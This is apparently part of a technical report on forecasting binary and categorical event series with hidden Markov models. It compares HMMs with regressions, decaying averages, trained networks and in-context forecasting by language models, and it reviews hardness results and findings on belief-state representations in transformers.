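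The hidden Markov model's advantage over simpler models grows when states last longer and single events provide less evidence about the current state. Suppose states last 100 steps on average and the probability of an event is 0.1 in one state and 0.4 in the other. Using the last observation alone then reduces the Brier score by only 1.4%. Useful evidence is spread over dozens of steps, and even a ten-step window has 1,024 possible patterns.

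The number of possible patterns grows faster when events fall into several categories. With the five groups of news events used for the Middle East, a Markov chain based on the last three days has 500 probabilities to estimate, while a four-state HMM has 28.

### Whether a better algorithm could avoid the cost

An HMM has few parameters, which suggests that it should need much less data than a table of patterns. Sharan and colleagues note that this is true with unlimited computing time. They also prove that it does not hold for practical algorithms on some HMMs with many states, but the proof relies on unproven assumptions.

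In their binary construction, the process produces *k* random digits, followed by several check digits. Each check digit indicates, with occasional errors, whether a fixed but unknown subset of the *k* digits contains an odd or even number of ones. An HMM can generate this sequence by tracking in its hidden state whether each count is odd or even so far. Anyone who knows the subsets can predict the check digits well. The difficulty is finding the subsets from data, which is a well-known hard problem called learning parity with noise.

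The fastest method that Sharan and colleagues cite needs about 2<sup>*k*/log *k*</sup> examples. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) explains that the method adds examples together until all but one of the unknowns cancel. Each addition also mixes in more errors, so the method has to find small sets of examples that cancel, which requires a very large number of them to search through.

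For sequences with many categories, the proof instead assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random set of constraints from one with a hidden near-solution unless the set is very large. As of December 2026, no one appears to have refuted this assumption. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds limits that match the assumption for one powerful family of algorithms, sum-of-squares, but not for efficient algorithms in general. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) still bases an encryption scheme partly on a closely related assumption.

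This does not make a two-state model of rain or attacks hard to fit. Sharan and colleagues point out that their constructions are very sensitive to noise, and most real event series are unlike a process in which changing one early digit reverses a later one. The result rules out a shortcut that works for every HMM, so a forecaster has to rely on the process being simpler than the worst case.

### Regression on past events

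Logistic regression avoids the table of patterns by giving each of the last ℓ observations its own weight and adding the weights on the log-odds scale. With ten observations, it needs 11 numbers instead of 1,024. Outside variables, such as the season or an interest rate, can be added as extra terms.

The drawback is that an event has the same effect on the log-odds regardless of the other observations. In the quiet/active example, a regression on the last two observations can be given weights that make its forecasts correct after two blanks, after an event then a blank, and after a blank then an event. With those weights, it forecasts 0.495 after two events, but the correct forecast is 0.388. In the HMM, the second event raises the log-odds less because the first has already made the active state likely. A regression fitted to data would spread this error over all four patterns. The error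 would have little effect on average accuracy, since only 4% of steps follow two events in a row, but the risk is highest on those steps.

An even simpler rival is a decaying average of past events. For the quiet/active example, the best version is

forecast = 0.084 + 0.167 × (*x<sub>T</sub>* + 0.583 *x*<sub>*T*−1</sub> + 0.583<sup>2</sup> *x*<sub>*T*−2</sub> + …)

A decaying average of past events has three numbers to estimate, one fewer than the HMM, and reduces the Brier score by 6.0%, against 6.1% for the HMM filter. The results are close because correlations in a two-state binary HMM shrink by the same factor with every extra step, so the best weighted sum of past events always has weights that decay in this way. In the case with states that last 100 steps, a decaying average reduces the Brier score by 6.9%, about five times as much as the last observation alone. Events more than ten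 steps back carry almost half of its total weight, so a table of recent patterns could hardly forecast as well.

For binary events, a decaying average is therefore a much harder reference forecast to beat than the base rate, and most of the HMM studies in this report did not use it. The case for an HMM is stronger when the record contains several categories or gaps. A table of patterns has no entry for a missing week, and a weighted sum needs a substitute for the missing value, but the HMM's filter only has to apply the transition matrix. An HMM can also do better when some observations are nearly conclusive. If attacks never happen in the quiet state, one attack proves the group is active, but a weighted sum treats it like any other.

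### Networks trained from scratch

Like the filter, a recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers that summarise the past and updates them after each observation. But it has to learn the updating rule from data, whereas an HMM's rule comes from probability theory, with only a few parameters to estimate.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, trained a small LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) and a small transformer (the type behind today's language models) on individual sequences from artificial HMMs. The sequences had at most 2,048 observations, while even the small LSTM has over 1,000 adjustable weights. The accuracy of both networks was unstable as the sequences grew longer. Part of this instability is noise, since training was slow and the researchers averaged over only 16 sequences.

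Neural networks do learn these processes when they have enough data. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on 4,000 sequences from a single three-state HMM, more than eight million observations in all. The trained network relied mostly on about the last six observations, and its weights for turning them into a forecast almost exactly matched those of the best fixed-window regression. This is a short-memory forecast of the kind Sharan and colleagues describe. But twenty years of monthly conflict data contain only 240 observations per country, so a network for such data has to learn from many countries together or from some other source.

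### Language models as forecasters

A large language model is already trained on a vast amount of text. A forecaster can paste a sequence into its prompt and ask what comes next, without changing the model. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In 2025 Dai and colleagues tested open language models from the Qwen and Llama families on 234 artificial HMMs with 2 to 64 hidden states and 2 to 64 observation categories. They generated 4,096 sequences from each HMM and wrote the observations as letters. After giving a language model between 4 and 2,048 observations, they recorded how often the next letter was the one it gave the highest probability. They counted a language model as having reached the optimum when its accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of the benchmark and at least 95% of it.

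The language models reached the benchmark in many settings, and did so reliably when the process was fairly predictable and the states changed quickly. They also did better overall than Markov chains, Baum–Welch and the networks trained from scratch. The benchmark is a little too easy because, although it used the true parameters, it treated the Viterbi algorithm's label for the present state as certain. Accuracy is also a poor score for uncommon events, but Dai and colleagues compared the full probabilities too, and those from the language models usually moved steadily towards the true ones.

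The language models did badly when transitions or observations were almost completely random, where even the benchmark hardly beat guessing, and when the states changed slowly. In a 16-state HMM whose transition matrix had a second eigenvalue of 0.95, the language model was still behind the benchmark after 2,048 observations. The failure on slowly changing states matters more here, because long-lasting states make event forecasts useful more than a step or two ahead.

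The paper also includes two sets of real data on animals making choices. Seven mice saw an image on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to report the side. Given over 1,000 earlier trials, the language model predicted 86.2% of their choices on average, compared with 82.2% for an HMM that neuroscientists had designed for this task. The first figure leaves out the early trials, when the language model had little data, so the two averages may not cover the same choices. Rats in the other dataset chose between two sides whose chances of a reward drifted over time. The language model improved only slightly with more data on the rats and did much worse than the best specialised model. The rats' task is closer to forecasting attacks or defaults, because no image indicates the likely outcome.

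### What the follow-up changed

The 2026 study, by largely the same team, used a better benchmark (the filter with the true parameters) and a stronger version of Baum–Welch. It tested 12 open models with up to 8 billion parameters on 75 HMMs. All the HMMs had four hidden states, and a third of the HMMs were binary.

Baum–Welch was slow and unreliable in the first study, but in the second, with ten random starting points per sequence, it was accurate even on very short records, where the language models were less accurate. This suggests that the earlier result was partly due to poor starting points. Dai and colleagues did give Baum–Welch the correct number of states, which a real forecaster would not know. The results on short records are still the more relevant ones for events, because most event records are short.

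The language models' forecasts generally approached the optimum as the record grew, but most models could not reliably continue a sequence of one repeated letter, perhaps because such text is rare in their training data. The accuracy of one Llama model dropped sharply at 4,096 observations, and the OLMo models got worse beyond about 1,000, so adding more history could make a forecast less accurate.

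Dai and colleagues also compared the language models with regressions on a window of recent observations. These regressions came closest to explaining how the language models work, though no single method matched the models everywhere. The team concludes that language models use finite-window approximations even where a longer memory would improve the forecast. If so, a forecaster could get much of the same result from a logistic regression, which takes less computation and is easier to inspect.

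Neither study covers rainfall, earthquakes, defaults or armed conflict. The models were also small by late-2026 standards, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

### State probabilities inside a transformer

Some transformers appear to compute something like the filter. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that, in transformers trained on the output of an HMM, a linear formula could recover the filtered state probabilities from the network's internal activity. The training data included neither the states nor any explicit indication that they existed.

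Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found the same in six ordinary language models that were given HMM sequences only in the prompt. Across 40 HMMs, the best linear formula for each explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the filtered probabilities. When the researchers altered the models' internal activity to represent different state probabilities, the forecasts generally shifted to match. Inserting random probabilities did not have this effect.

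The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically forecast about as accurately as the best Markov chain on the last three to five observations. Balcells and colleagues found that the activity inside the models often contained enough information for a better forecast than the one they gave. The researchers had chosen HMMs that the models could predict well, and they acknowledge that the models might represent some other quantity from which the state probabilities can be calculated. Dai and colleagues could read off the state probabilities accurately in one of the OLMo models, but changing them there did not change the forecast.
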